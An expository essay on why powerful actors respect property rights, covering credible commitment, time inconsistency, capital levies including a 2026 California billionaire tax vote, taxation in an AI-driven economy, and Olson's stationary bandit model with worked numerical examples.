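# Why the Powerful Respect Property Rights: Theories of Credible Commitment

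## The problem of promising not to take

In economics and political science, the problem of credible commitment is that a powerful actor struggles to make others believe a promise that nobody can force it to keep. The best-known case concerns property. Owners depend on a government's courts, police and army to protect what they own from thieves and invaders, but the government can use the same institutions to take it. Much of the modern literature starts from this dilemma. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets need both a well-designed economic system and a political foundation that limits the state's ability to confiscate wealth.

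Weakening the government does not solve the problem. Besley and Ghatak's *Property Rights and Economic Development* (2010) distinguishes three ways a state can fail owners. A predatory state is strong but cannot limit its own power. In an anarchic state, warlords and mafias hold the force, and each can seize property. An ineffective state has a monopoly of force but has never built the courts and land registries that owners need. A ruler who disarms therefore replaces predation with anarchy. Rajan and Zingales's *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights* argues that in most countries today the critical threat to an owner is a strong government, not covetous neighbors, whom such a government can always beat down.

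Such governments have taken a great deal. Besley and Ghatak listed cases across some 700 years, beginning with Philip IV of France, who from 1307 seized the assets of the Knights Templar, a military order that ran an international banking network. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII of England took the monasteries' land, by some estimates more than 30 percent of all the land in the country. Mexico took foreign-owned farms, railways and oil companies in 1936–38. A list like this omits the times when a ruler considered seizing something and held back.

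### The terms

Besley and Ghatak define a property right as an owner's right to use a good or an asset. It can also include the right to transfer the asset by sale, gift or bequest, and it usually includes the right to contract over it, for instance by renting it out or mortgaging it. What the law grants may differ from what an owner can keep. Mueller, an economist at the University of Brasilia, reserves the term "economic property rights" for what people hold in fact, after bearing the costs of capturing and keeping it. Mueller's sense is the one that matters here, because a title deed gives an owner little protection from a ruler who ignores it.

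Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent and without full compensation, whether by seizure or by confiscatory tax. The difference between a confiscatory tax and an ordinary one is a matter of degree.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because, when the time comes, either keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or the promiser will be unable to break it. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North took this distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who called the first kind of credibility motivational and the second imperative. Ulysses tied to the mast is the standard example of the imperative kind, because he still wants to steer toward the Sirens but cannot.

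A rule is self-enforcing if every party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, with no outside enforcer. Its credibility is therefore of the motivational kind. A constitution is self-enforcing, in the wording of Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast that appears in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, when the actors with the power to disrupt it choose not to. For a sovereign's promises, the two kinds of credibility are harder to separate than they seem, because someone has to enforce any constraint on the ruler. If the ruler commands everyone who could do so, the constraint lasts only as long as those people prefer to enforce it.

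The underlying problem is time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on it. This problem has little to do with greed. Besley and Ghatak cite a 1977 result by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed that limits on state power may be desirable even for a benevolent government if it cannot commit to its future policy.

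### One harvest

In a simple game that illustrates the problem, an owner decides whether to spend 50 on planting a crop that will be worth 100. After the harvest, a ruler decides whether to take the whole crop or collect a tax of 10.

| Owner's choice | Ruler's choice | Owner's gain | Ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not plant | (nothing to take) | 0 | 0 |
| Plants | Takes the crop | −50 | 100 |
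| Plants | Collects the tax | 40 | 10 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once the crop is in the barn, the ruler takes it, because taking it yields 100 and taxing it yields only 10. The owner foresees this, expects to lose 50 by planting, and leaves the field empty. Both end with nothing, though planting followed by the tax would have left both better off. A promise from the ruler changes none of these payoffs, so the owner has no reason to believe it. The power to take the crop therefore hurts the ruler too, who would collect 10 if taking it were impossible.

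Real owners rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, and Besley and Ghatak modeled a graded one. A farmer puts in effort *e* and gets a harvest worth *A* with probability √*e*, and nothing otherwise. With probability τ, somebody expropriates the harvest. The farmer weighs the expected gain against the leisure given up and chooses *e* = ((1−τ)*A*/2)², so expected output is (1−τ)*A*²/2. If *A* is 2, a farmer who faces no risk of expropriation supplies an effort of 1 and produces 2 on average. A one-in-two risk reduces effort to a quarter and average output to 1. Because this farmer cares only about averages, a 50 percent tax that is sure to be collected reduces effort and output by the same amount as an even chance of losing the whole harvest.

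The result depends on the effort being sunk, meaning that the farmer has already made it and cannot recover it when the taker decides. It also understates the loss, because owners whose property is insecure spend time guarding it, which Besley and Ghatak call guard labor. Where time is short, those hours come out of production.

Field evidence supports the claim that insecurity changes behavior. Besley and Ghatak review work by Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry in Ghana, where local political authorities allocate land. Farmers without political office were less confident of keeping their plots, so they left them fallow for shorter periods and lost significant profits per unit of land. In a survey of firms in post-communist countries, Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff found that owners with weak property rights reinvested less of their profits even when bank loans were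 available. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. Countries with a higher risk of expropriation are poorer, but poverty might cause the risk, or a third factor might cause both.

### Many harvests

A ruler who faces only one harvest has no future revenue to lose by seizing it. Suppose instead that the owner decides every year whether to plant, and that after a seizure no owner ever plants again. The ruler can then either seize 100 this year and get nothing afterwards, or collect 10 a year starting now.

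How these compare depends on the ruler's discount factor, written *d*: the value today of one unit received next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls with impatience and with the risk of losing power. The stream of taxes is worth 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + …, which sums to 10/(1−*d*). Restraint pays only if

10/(1−*d*) ≥ 100,

and so only if *d* is at least 0.9. A ruler at 0.95 values the taxes at 200 and leaves the crop alone. A ruler at 0.8 values them at 50 and takes it. Nor does it help the impatient ruler to wait a year and seize then: that plan yields 10 now and 100*d* later, which beats an immediate seizure only above the same 0.9.

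For any prize *P* and yearly flow *T*, the condition is *d* ≥ 1 − *T*/*P*. Doubling the prize to 200 raises the threshold to 0.95, while doubling the flow to 20 lowers it to 0.8. In the harvest game *T*/*P* is the tax rate, so, oddly, a ruler's promise is harder to believe when the tax is lighter. The owner will plant at any tax below 50, and a ruler who collects close to 50 needs a discount factor of only about 0.5 to be trustworthy. The threshold is higher for long-lived assets such as a mine or a canal. They hold many years of value that the ruler can seize at once, so the yearly flow is small relative to the prize, and only a very patient ruler will leave them alone.

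A ruler's expected tenure affects the discount factor, *d*. Suppose a ruler who was sure of staying in power would value a unit received next year at 0.95 of a unit today. If the ruler has a chance *q* of losing power each year, the discount factor becomes 0.95 × (1−*q*), which falls below 0.9 once *q* passes roughly 5 percent. If a war raises that risk to 20 percent, the discount factor falls to 0.76 and the future taxes are worth about 42, against 100 for seizure. A known departure date is even more harmful, because in the final year the ruler has no future taxes to lose by seizing, so nobody plants. The ruler then has no future taxes to lose in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

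North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, put this argument at the center of their account of early modern Europe. Wars grew steadily more expensive and threatened rulers' survival. A sovereign fighting for survival discounts the future heavily, so the one-time gain from repudiating a debt seems large compared with the future loans he would lose. They concluded that a ruler can become believable either by building a record of responsible behavior or by submitting to rules that leave no room for breaking the promise. Their own case, the English settlement of 1688, relied on such rules. They found very few historical examples of a lasting record of responsible behavior, because fiscal need sooner or later led rulers to break their promises. Their view of reputation may be a little too pessimistic, since they also cite research by John Veitch on medieval states, which by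 and large honored their debts apart from a series of major repudiations. Reputation seems to have worked in ordinary years but failed in emergencies, so it offers limited reassurance to an owner whose wealth must survive both.

In the exceptions, the ruler had found a second and more plentiful source of funds, so impatience was not the only reason for the seizure. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV turned on the Templars in similar circumstances. In the game, if new lenders or taxpayers can replace half of the 10 a year that a seizure would cost, the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If they can replace all of it, no ruler with a discount factor below 1 holds back.

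The ruler's restraint also depends on the assumption that owners never plant again. Seizing yields 90 more than the tax in the year it happens. If owners resume planting after nine years or fewer, the ruler loses at most nine tax payments of 10, which are worth less than 90 after discounting, so even the most patient ruler gains by seizing. Owners have to stay away for a very long time to deter seizure, and hungry farmers or the heirs of lenders who lost money may well return sooner.

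### What can hold a taker back

In the repeated game, the ruler refrains from taking because he would lose future taxes. Owners who expect to lose their crops stop planting, to protect themselves rather than to retaliate. North describes an absolute ruler who reasons this way about everything his subjects have. He could confiscate it all once, or force them to work and keep whatever exceeds subsistence, but policing forced labor is costly, and he earns more by letting them keep part of what they add. North notes that slave owners found it profitable to grant slaves certain rights for the same reason. The ruler also has a reason to limit his subjects' wealth and freedom, since richer and freer subjects have more means to overthrow him. Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", a ruler who takes a limited share because he expects to stay, is the best-known example in this family of theories.

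Punishment by others, such as a revolt, boycott or coup, adds a penalty for seizing property, on top of the lost future income. If a seizure of 100 brings a penalty of 50, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. At a penalty of 90, even a ruler who cares nothing for the future has no reason to take more than the tax. Punishment is therefore the natural way to restrain a short-sighted ruler, who is not swayed by future income. In Huang's (2022) model, a strong government and the rule of law coexist only when common people can defend themselves collectively against the state.

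Punishers also face a commitment problem. Punishing is dangerous and expensive, and once the property is gone, they may prefer to do nothing. Besley and Ghatak's list includes cases in which punishment did follow. After Mexico's expropriations, an Anglo-American boycott cut its oil exports, and foreign direct investment fell by more than two thirds between 1935 and 1940. After Iran took over British oil facilities in 1951, Britain boycotted Iranian oil, and in 1953 forces backed by Britain and the United States toppled the government. Although severe, neither penalty had deterred the seizure it followed.

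Belief or habit can restrain a ruler who would gain from taking and would get away with it. The ruler may think taking is wrong or never consider it, or the ruler's officials may not know how to treat an order to seize a neighbor's farm as lawful. North ignored such informal norms in his earlier writing but came to regard them as critical to how institutions work. He also doubted that people make large political choices the way the economist's calculating ruler does. In the game, a norm either reduces the utility the ruler gets from taking or keeps the ruler from considering it. The effect of norms is hard to measure because, when a ruler who believes in property rights also profits from respecting them, belief and self-interest predict the same conduct. Theorists can separate the two explanations only in cases where the profit disappears.

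These sources of restraint require very different things of the ruled, and each mechanism built on them should be judged by what it requires. Future gain restrains a ruler only if the ruled produce something the ruler wants and can stop producing it. If the yearly flow in the formula is zero, the threshold becomes 1, which no ruler meets. Punishment works only if the ruled can hurt the ruler, or if somebody who can will do it for them. Belief works only as long as the powerful regard the ruled as rightful owners, but it doesn't depend on their labor or strength.

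How a regime treats people depends on how much it needs them. Weingast's 1994 working paper, *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, sorts citizens by what they contribute to a government's survival. A regime attends closely to its core supporters and bargains with the marginal groups whose backing keeps it in power. It can ignore supporters it could do without. It typically treats groups outside its coalition as people to tax, and a promise of reform means little to them because they have no recourse if the regime changes its mind. Rajan and Zingales make a similar argument about property. They argue that holdings are relatively easy to defend when their owners are the people who use them most productively, and much harder to defend when the owners merely collect rents.

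## Taxing capital after it has been invested

The ruler in the harvest game keeps what he takes, but even a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare can face the same temptation, because existing capital is the least harmful thing it can tax. Suppose an investor can put 100 into a plant that will pay back 110. Once the plant exists, a levy of 50 does not reduce current output, because the machines run as before and nobody can turn them back into the money spent on them. But an investor who expects the levy will not build the plant, since he would put in 100 and keep only 60.

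A capital levy is a tax on existing wealth that the government presents as a one-off. It is harmless only if investors did not expect it and do not expect another.

### Why a benevolent government breaks its promise

Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describes a government that chooses policies for two periods. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government that plans at the start considers this influence as well as the second policy's direct effect on welfare. By the second period the earlier decisions are fixed, so a government that can choose again considers only the effects still to come. It usually picks a different policy, even though its aims have not changed and it has learned nothing new. People foresee the switch, as the owner in the harvest game does, and the plan fails.

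Kydland and Prescott also describe this problem in flood control and patents. It may be best if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, and nobody would if the government could commit to never building dams there. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they are built. Similarly, once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, even though fewer people would invent anything without patents. Kydland and Prescott proposed making policy rules hard to change, for instance by letting a new rule take effect only after two years.

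Stanley Fischer applied the argument to capital in a 1980 paper, *Dynamic Inconsistency, Cooperation and the Benevolent Dissembling Government*. In the first period, households divide what they have between consumption and capital. In the second, they work, and the government taxes wages and capital to pay for a public good. The government wants what the typical household wants, but every tax available to it changes behavior. A wage tax discourages work. A capital tax discourages saving if people expect it, but by the second period they have already saved. The government would therefore like to promise a low capital tax and later impose a high one, so that it can tax wages less.

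Suppose everyone is both an investor and a worker, and the government needs 50 per person for hospitals. Suppose also that taxing wages would make people work less, wasting a further 15 per person. The table uses these invented numbers and leaves out the hospitals' cost and benefit, which are the same in every case.

| What happens | Gain from the plant | Waste from the wage tax | Total per person |
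|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises no levy and keeps its word | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| The government promises no levy, then imposes one | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Everyone expects the levy, so nobody builds | 0 | −15 | −15 |

Breaking the promise makes every citizen 15 better off, including the owners it surprises, which is why Fischer's title refers to a benevolent government that dissembles. But once people stop believing the promise, they end up in the last row, 10 worse off than if the government had been able to bind itself. Everyone would also gain if they all built plants and accepted the levy, but each person does better by spending the 100 and leaving the others to pay the levy.

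### Reputation, and the trouble with "once only"

A government that decides every year how to tax capital already invested has a reputation to lose. *Sustainable Plans* (1990), by V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, shows when that is enough to restrain it. The households in the model are too numerous to organize a punishment, and each decides whether to invest based on the taxes it expects. A plan is sustainable if, after every possible history, households are doing the best they can given the policy they expect, and the government prefers to continue the policy given how households will respond.

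Low taxes pass this test if the government would gain no more from a levy than it would lose if nobody ever invested again. In the example, it gains 15 once and loses 10 in every later year. By the same reasoning as in the repeated harvest game, the government keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least 0.6.

That condition is fairly easy to meet, but the result is fragile. Distrust can also last indefinitely, because a government that expects no investment whatever it does has no reason to hold back, and the theory does not predict which outcome a country will get. After a levy, both investors and the government would prefer to start over, which weakens the threat to stop investing. Emergencies also make a levy more tempting. The waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a war that doubles the revenue needed for one year raises the waste from taxing wages from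 15 to about 60. The required discount factor then rises to about 0.86.

Governments propose capital levies in emergencies and usually promise never to repeat them. But after the levy, the owner's remaining 60 is as firmly stuck in the plant as the original 110 was, and taxing wages is as wasteful as before. Unless something else has changed, the argument for the first levy also supports a second.

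Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argued that a levy need not damage later investment if investors fully anticipated the kind of event that triggers it, outsiders can verify that the event has happened, and the government does not control it. The levy then works like a contract clause that both sides knew about. A lost war might qualify, but a budget deficit is a poor candidate because the government helped to create it.

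### Levies in Europe and Japan

The First World War left European governments with enormous debts, and several turned to capital levies. Kędrzyński, who studied these taxes in central and eastern Europe, traces the idea to Britain and its first practical use to Italy and Germany. Germany's levy of December 1919 set rates of up to 65 percent but let owners pay over decades, and inflation destroyed the value of the instalments. In Switzerland, 87 percent of voters rejected a capital levy in 1922.

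Eichengreen's explanation for the poor record starts with political resistance. A levy transfers a great deal of wealth, so owners oppose it, and in a democracy their objections guarantee delay. Meanwhile they move capital abroad, which reduces what the levy can raise. The emergency that justified the levy also fades, so the levy begins to look like something a government might do in any year.

Fischer's model predicts a different failure, in which the government surprises people and then loses their trust. Most real governments never managed the surprise. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, notes that the International Monetary Fund drew on Eichengreen's survey in 2013 and found the failure to reduce debt more notable than any loss of credibility. Because so few levies worked, that finding is little evidence of how investors would react to one that did. It does suggest that slow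 legislation protects owners much as Kydland and Prescott's two-year rule was meant to.

Eichengreen's example of a successful capital levy is Japan after the Second World War, where rates went up to 90 percent. The United States imposed the levy during its occupation, under conditions that few countries could or would want to copy. Owners had little chance to delay it because important parts of the democratic process were suppressed. The levy also did less damage to the reputation of later Japanese governments, because investors had no strong reason to expect a second levy from a government that had not chosen the first.

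### California's one-time tax

In November 2026, California voted on a levy designed to avoid the delay problem. Proposition 40 would have taken 5 percent of the net worth of billionaires resident in the state on January 1, 2026. According to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the tax would have been due in 2027, though taxpayers could have spread it over five years at extra cost. It generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, and required 90 percent of the revenue to go to health care. The rate was far from confiscatory, since *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman 2026) estimates that the group's wealth had grown by more than 30 percent in each of the previous three years.

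The residency date came ten months before the vote, so nobody could escape the tax by leaving during the campaign. But the initiative had become public on October 15, 2025, which gave billionaires eleven weeks to leave before the residency date. The California Budget Center described the early cutoff as an attempt to counter departures and expected a court challenge.

Josh Rauh's team at Stanford's Hoover Institution counted six publicly confirmed departures from California in those weeks. According to the team's essay, *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, the six took nearly 30 percent of the taxable wealth with them. The Hoover Institution put that wealth at up to $536 billion and named Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, among those who had left. A 5 percent tax on that much wealth would be about $27 billion. The timing suggests that the tax caused the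 departures, though some of the six might have moved anyway.

Partly because of these moves, revenue forecasts ranged from about $100 billion, by Boll and colleagues, to about $30 billion in the Stanford estimate, as CBS News reported it. Much of the gap depends on where Sergey Brin and Larry Page lived. In their July 2026 revision, Boll and colleagues still listed both men as residents who were considering leaving, whereas Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* reports that Brin moved to Nevada before the deadline. Neither team was neutral. Saez had given the measure's drafters unpaid advice, and one of those drafters, the law professor David Gamage, called the Hoover work a "bad faith analysis" in CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California’s Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*. The state's Legislative Analyst forecast only "tens of billions of dollars", which does not settle which estimate is closer.

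Gamage objected that the Hoover team assumed billionaires would keep leaving because of a one-time tax. Departures after the residency date are a good test of whether people believed the promise that the tax would happen only once. Anyone who still lived in California on January 2 would owe the tax wherever they went next. Leaving after that date made sense as tax planning only for someone who expected another levy or thought a court would throw out the date. Opponents argued in the voter guide that politicians would be back for more when the money ran out. Boll and colleagues also estimated the revenue from a permanent annual wealth tax, which probably added to that suspicion.

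California had little future revenue at risk. Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay the state about $3.2 billion a year in income tax, or 2.4 percent of its income tax revenue. If all of them left for good, the lost income tax would take about 31 years to cancel out a $100 billion levy and about nine to cancel out a $30 billion one, before any discounting. They also point out that corporate tax depends on a company's sales in the state and property tax on its buildings there, so California would still collect both if the owner moved to Nevada. The owner can change legal residence within weeks, but the plant stays where it is, as in the textbook example.

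Voters rejected the measure by 52 percent, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*. The committee leading the opposition had raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Organized resistance clearly mattered, and so did the argument about future taxes. Governor Gavin Newsom, who has supported higher taxes on the wealthy, opposed this one partly because he expected it to drive taxpayers out and weaken the state's finances.

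On the same ballot, voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans similar levies in the future. The California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* explains that the measure forbids new state taxes on owning financial assets or other personal property, and limits retroactive taxes. Legislators cannot override it, but it constrains voters much less, because they can repeal it with another ballot measure. The levy was itself a ballot measure, and its supporters have already hinted that they may try again in 2028.

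It is harder to tell whether the proposal reduced new investment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, who backed the tax, said that California had attracted more venture funding since it was proposed. That is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, but the state was in an AI boom, and investors may well have expected the measure to fail.

### When wages no longer fund the state

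In Fischer's model, the government is tempted to tax capital that has already been invested because taxing wages is wasteful, so a fall in wages could change that temptation. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study an economy in which machines can do essentially all valuable work. They find that the most a government can raise from labor, as a share of output, is (1−α)/(1+ε(1−α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, this maximum falls from half of output when capital earns a third of income to under 10 percent when it earns nine tenths.

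They expect taxation to move first to consumption. Direct taxes on capital would become the main source of revenue only later, when AI systems absorb much of what they produce and people consume little of it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put more weight on capital. In their framework, capital's share of income eventually approaches one, so only policies that affect its ownership or returns can reduce inequality.

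Korinek and Lockwood assume that tax rates stay constant over time. They also leave out a direct levy on existing capital, because it raises concerns about time consistency and could be criticized as expropriation. In effect, they ask which taxes would be best if people could trust the government to stick to them.

Without that trust, the shift has two opposing effects. In the hospital example, if wages fall by half, the government must double the wage tax rate to raise the same 50, which roughly doubles the waste from 15 to 30. This makes a levy more attractive and raises the discount factor needed to resist it from 0.6 to 0.75. But if AI also makes new plants more productive, so that each earns 40 instead of 10, frightening investors away costs four times as much, and the threshold falls to about 0.43. In a capital-based economy, a patient government therefore has more reason to protect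 investors, while an impatient one has more to gain from a levy.

A consumption tax only partly solves this problem. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth, because owners pay the tax when they spend their savings. They calculate that funding American government entirely this way would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. By their formula, introducing that rate from zero would act like a 27 percent levy on existing wealth. A steady consumption tax does not discourage saving, so it removes much of the reason for a separate levy. However, an unexpected increase in the rate would again act as a levy on existing wealth, and savers who expect an increase will spend before it takes effect.

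Redistribution also becomes a stronger motive. In the version of their model without labor, people differ only in their initial wealth, and the government can get ever closer to its ideal of equal consumption by raising the consumption tax without limit. In practice, administrative problems and evasion would stop it well short of that ideal. A government that wants equality and has not reached it still has a reason to take from existing owners, however little waste its other taxes cause.

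For the later stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital, while people live on what the government collects from it. The best annual tax rate is about 4 percent, the rate at which people discount the future. The government takes no more than that because it wants capital to grow and provide revenue next year. In this model, even a government free to reset the rate every year would choose the same 4 percent. The commitment problem seems to be solved only because the model assumes the owner has preferences under which its spending does not respond to taxes. If the owner spent faster when it expected a heavy tax, time inconsistency would return. The model also assumes that a government can still collect taxes from an entity that owns everything productive.

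Korinek and Lockwood also suggest spreading ownership before the wealth arrives, through public investment funds or by giving citizens shares in AI companies. A government that already holds shares can collect dividends without a levy. Shares that citizens own are less secure, because they are existing capital too, and a later government could tax them without immediately reducing output.

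## Stationary and roving bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) considered a ruler who cared only about his own wealth and power. He argued that such a ruler would often let his subjects keep much of what they produce, because he could collect more that way.

Olson got the idea from reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. They conquered territory, taxed its people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, since Feng robbed them continuously while roving bandits soon moved on.

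### Why a bandit settles down

A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next band. The villagers expect this and produce little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who can hold the village and keep other thieves out, whom Olson called a stationary bandit, gains more by taking a regular share and leaving the rest. The villagers then have a reason to plant, save and build, and he gets a share of what they add. The same interest leads him to forbid murder, which would leave him fewer people to tax, and to provide other public goods if they raise taxable income enough to be worth the expense.

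Olson thought government usually began when whoever could organize the most violence found it profitable to stay and provide order. A band of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can see whether the others are doing their part. In a society of a million, a person who works for public order supplies all of the effort but receives about a millionth of the benefit. Olson knew of no large society that had established order through a contract among its members.

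Mancur Olson disliked the term "predatory state" for rule by a stationary bandit, because he thought such a ruler was more like a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, than a wolf that preys on elk. Ranchers also send their cattle to slaughter, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

The stationary bandit holds back because he has an encompassing interest, a stake in total output large enough that he bears much of the damage his taking causes. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1998) models this idea formally and shows how the size of the stake determines how much a ruler takes.

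### The tax a selfish ruler chooses

In a simple version of the model, an economy produces 100 with no tax and 100(1−*t*) at tax rate *t*. An autocrat who wants as much revenue as possible maximizes 100*t*(1−*t*). Rates of 20 and 80 percent both bring in 16, because output is 80 at the lower rate and only 20 at the higher one. The best rate for him is 50 percent, which brings in 25. Above that rate, he loses more from the fall in output than he gains from taking a larger share.

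Now suppose that a majority of voters sets the tax and pays the revenue to itself. Its members also work and invest, and they earn a share *F* of all after-tax market income. Their total income is

100(1−*t*) × [*t* + *F*(1−*t*)],

which is largest when

*t* = (1−2*F*) / (2(1−*F*)).

If the majority earns a quarter of market income, it chooses a tax rate of about 33 percent. Once its share reaches half, its best rate is zero.

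| Who sets the tax | Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Income left after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A majority earning a quarter of market income | 33% | 67 | 22 | 44 |
| A majority earning half of market income | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The majority in the second row is as selfish as the autocrat, but it also has earnings that rise with output. A slight cut from the autocrat's rate of 50 percent costs almost no revenue, because output grows by enough to make up for it, so the majority gains from the cut while the autocrat does not. The majority receives 33.3 in taxes and earnings at its own rate, compared with 31.25 at the autocrat's. McGuire and Olson call a majority a "super-encompassing" interest if it earns enough to stop redistributing altogether. The zero in the table refers only to redistribution, since even this majority would tax itself to pay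 for roads and police.

By this argument, a large stake in the economy restrains those in power, and democracy helps only where it gives them one. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. Such a group bears so little of the damage it does that it has a reason to stop only when society loses at least a hundred times what the group gains. A country run by many lobbies could therefore treat property worse than an autocrat would.

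The size of the ruler's stake also determines what he builds. An autocrat who taxes at 50 percent gets half of any increase in output, so he spends a dollar on public goods only if it adds at least two dollars to output. He will pay $10 for a canal that adds $30 to output, because he collects $15, but he won't pay $10 for one that adds $15, although his subjects would gain from it.

### Whether the subjects gain

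Olson concluded that people are better off under a stationary bandit than under anarchy. In the example, that depends on how much the roving bandits were taking. If they seize 80 percent of output on average, production falls to 20 and the villagers keep 4, so they are much better off with a ruler who leaves them 25. But bandits may be disorganized, and villagers can hide grain or run away. If the bandits take only 30 percent, production is 70 and the villagers keep 49. A ruler who drives out the bandits and collects 50 percent then cuts the villagers' income from 49 to 25.

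In the model in Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), a state that taxes for its rulers' own ends can leave output and popular welfare lower than either organized banditry or anarchy would. Even useful public works can hurt the population once the ruler adjusts the tax. Suppose the ruler can collect only 30 percent of output because his tax collectors cannot reach the hills. He then builds a road that would raise output by a fifth at any given tax rate, but the road also lets the collectors in, and he raises the tax to 50 percent. Output falls from 70 to 60. The villagers' income falls from 49 to 30, while the ruler's revenue rises from 21 to 30. Moselle and Polak add that a "corrupt" state, which makes side deals with bandits, is especially harmful.

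Despite this objection, the ruler still has a reason to take less than everything. But he does so to protect his revenue, so his subjects benefit only where their income rises with it.

A more basic objection is that some rulers do not maximize revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen has offered Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held enormous power for decades and pursued policies that killed millions of the people who produced their revenue. Olson had a partial answer for Stalin. He thought that autocrats spend most of what they take on armies, prestige and conquest, and that Stalin's system extracted a larger share of output for the regime than any other had. On this view Stalin was a very effective stationary bandit, which suggests that a ruler can be one while giving his subjects little protection.

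Mao's rule is harder to explain with this theory. The Great Leap Forward, his campaign of forced collectivization and industrialization that began in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and it shrank the economy he was trying to build. He may have misjudged the consequences, or he may have cared more about remaking society than about output. The theory assumes a ruler who wants revenue and understands what produces it. If "revenue" can mean anything a ruler wants, the theory no longer predicts restraint.

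### How long the ruler expects to last

The tax calculation assumes that the ruler will remain in power to collect. Olson argues that a ruler who may lose power gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield over his remaining time in power is less than its total value. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. Even a settled ruler behaves like a roving bandit if he has no reason to consider the future.

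In the opening example, restraint required a discount factor of at least 0.9. If a ruler has a discount factor of 0.95 but only a 0.9 chance of staying in power each year, his effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so he seizes his subjects' property. Such a ruler is most tempted to seize long-lived assets, so his subjects have a reason to invest in things that pay off quickly.

Olson thought this explained why people cheered "long live the king" with some sincerity, and why they accepted hereditary succession even though a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate. Suppose the ruler values his son's revenue as much as his own, and the son inherits in half of the cases in which the father loses power. The family then has a 0.95 chance of keeping its income for another year, and the effective discount factor rises to about 0.9025, just enough for restraint. *Property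 rights in dictatorships*, which compares monarchies with military and party regimes, provides some evidence for this. It reports that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies, and attributes this to the effect of dynastic succession on rulers' time horizons.

But a patient ruler cannot guarantee that he will remain patient, or that his successor will be. No judge in an autocracy can overrule him, so his promise to respect property is reliable only while his circumstances stay the same. Olson found no example in history of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

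A ruler who wants to last may also have a reason to keep the country poor. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), argue that rulers block new technology and institutions when these would strengthen their rivals. Railways and factories raise taxable output, but they also bring workers together in cities and create rich people who don't depend on the court. With the numbers above, an innovation that lowered the ruler's yearly chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.85 would have to raise his revenue by about a third before he gained from allowing it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria held back railways and industry in the nineteenth century. They expect the most obstruction from rulers who are only moderately secure, because a fully entrenched ruler can allow growth without risking his position,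 and one who faces strong competition needs growth to survive.

Olson argues that property is more secure when a ruler expects to stay in power longer. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument suggests that this is truer of existing property than of new ventures, whose owners might one day threaten the ruler.

### Rulers' tenure across countries

In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested the link between an autocrat's tenure and property rights. They could not observe how long an autocrat expected to stay in power, so they used the number of years he had already ruled. This is reasonable if autocrats who have ruled longer are more likely to remain in power, and the record of coups supports that assumption. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32 percent in an autocrat's first year, 20 percent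 in his second, and below 10 percent in most years after the sixth.

Clague and colleagues explained this by arguing that an autocrat's power depends on expectations. Each officer obeys if he expects the other officers to obey, and every year of successful rule strengthens that expectation. Weaker rulers may also have fallen early, leaving the stronger ones in power. The test works under either explanation, since both imply that a ruler who has lasted ten years has better prospects than one who seized power last month. An old ruler may have less time left, but the researchers argued that the danger of a coup affects his conduct more than the prospect of a natural death.

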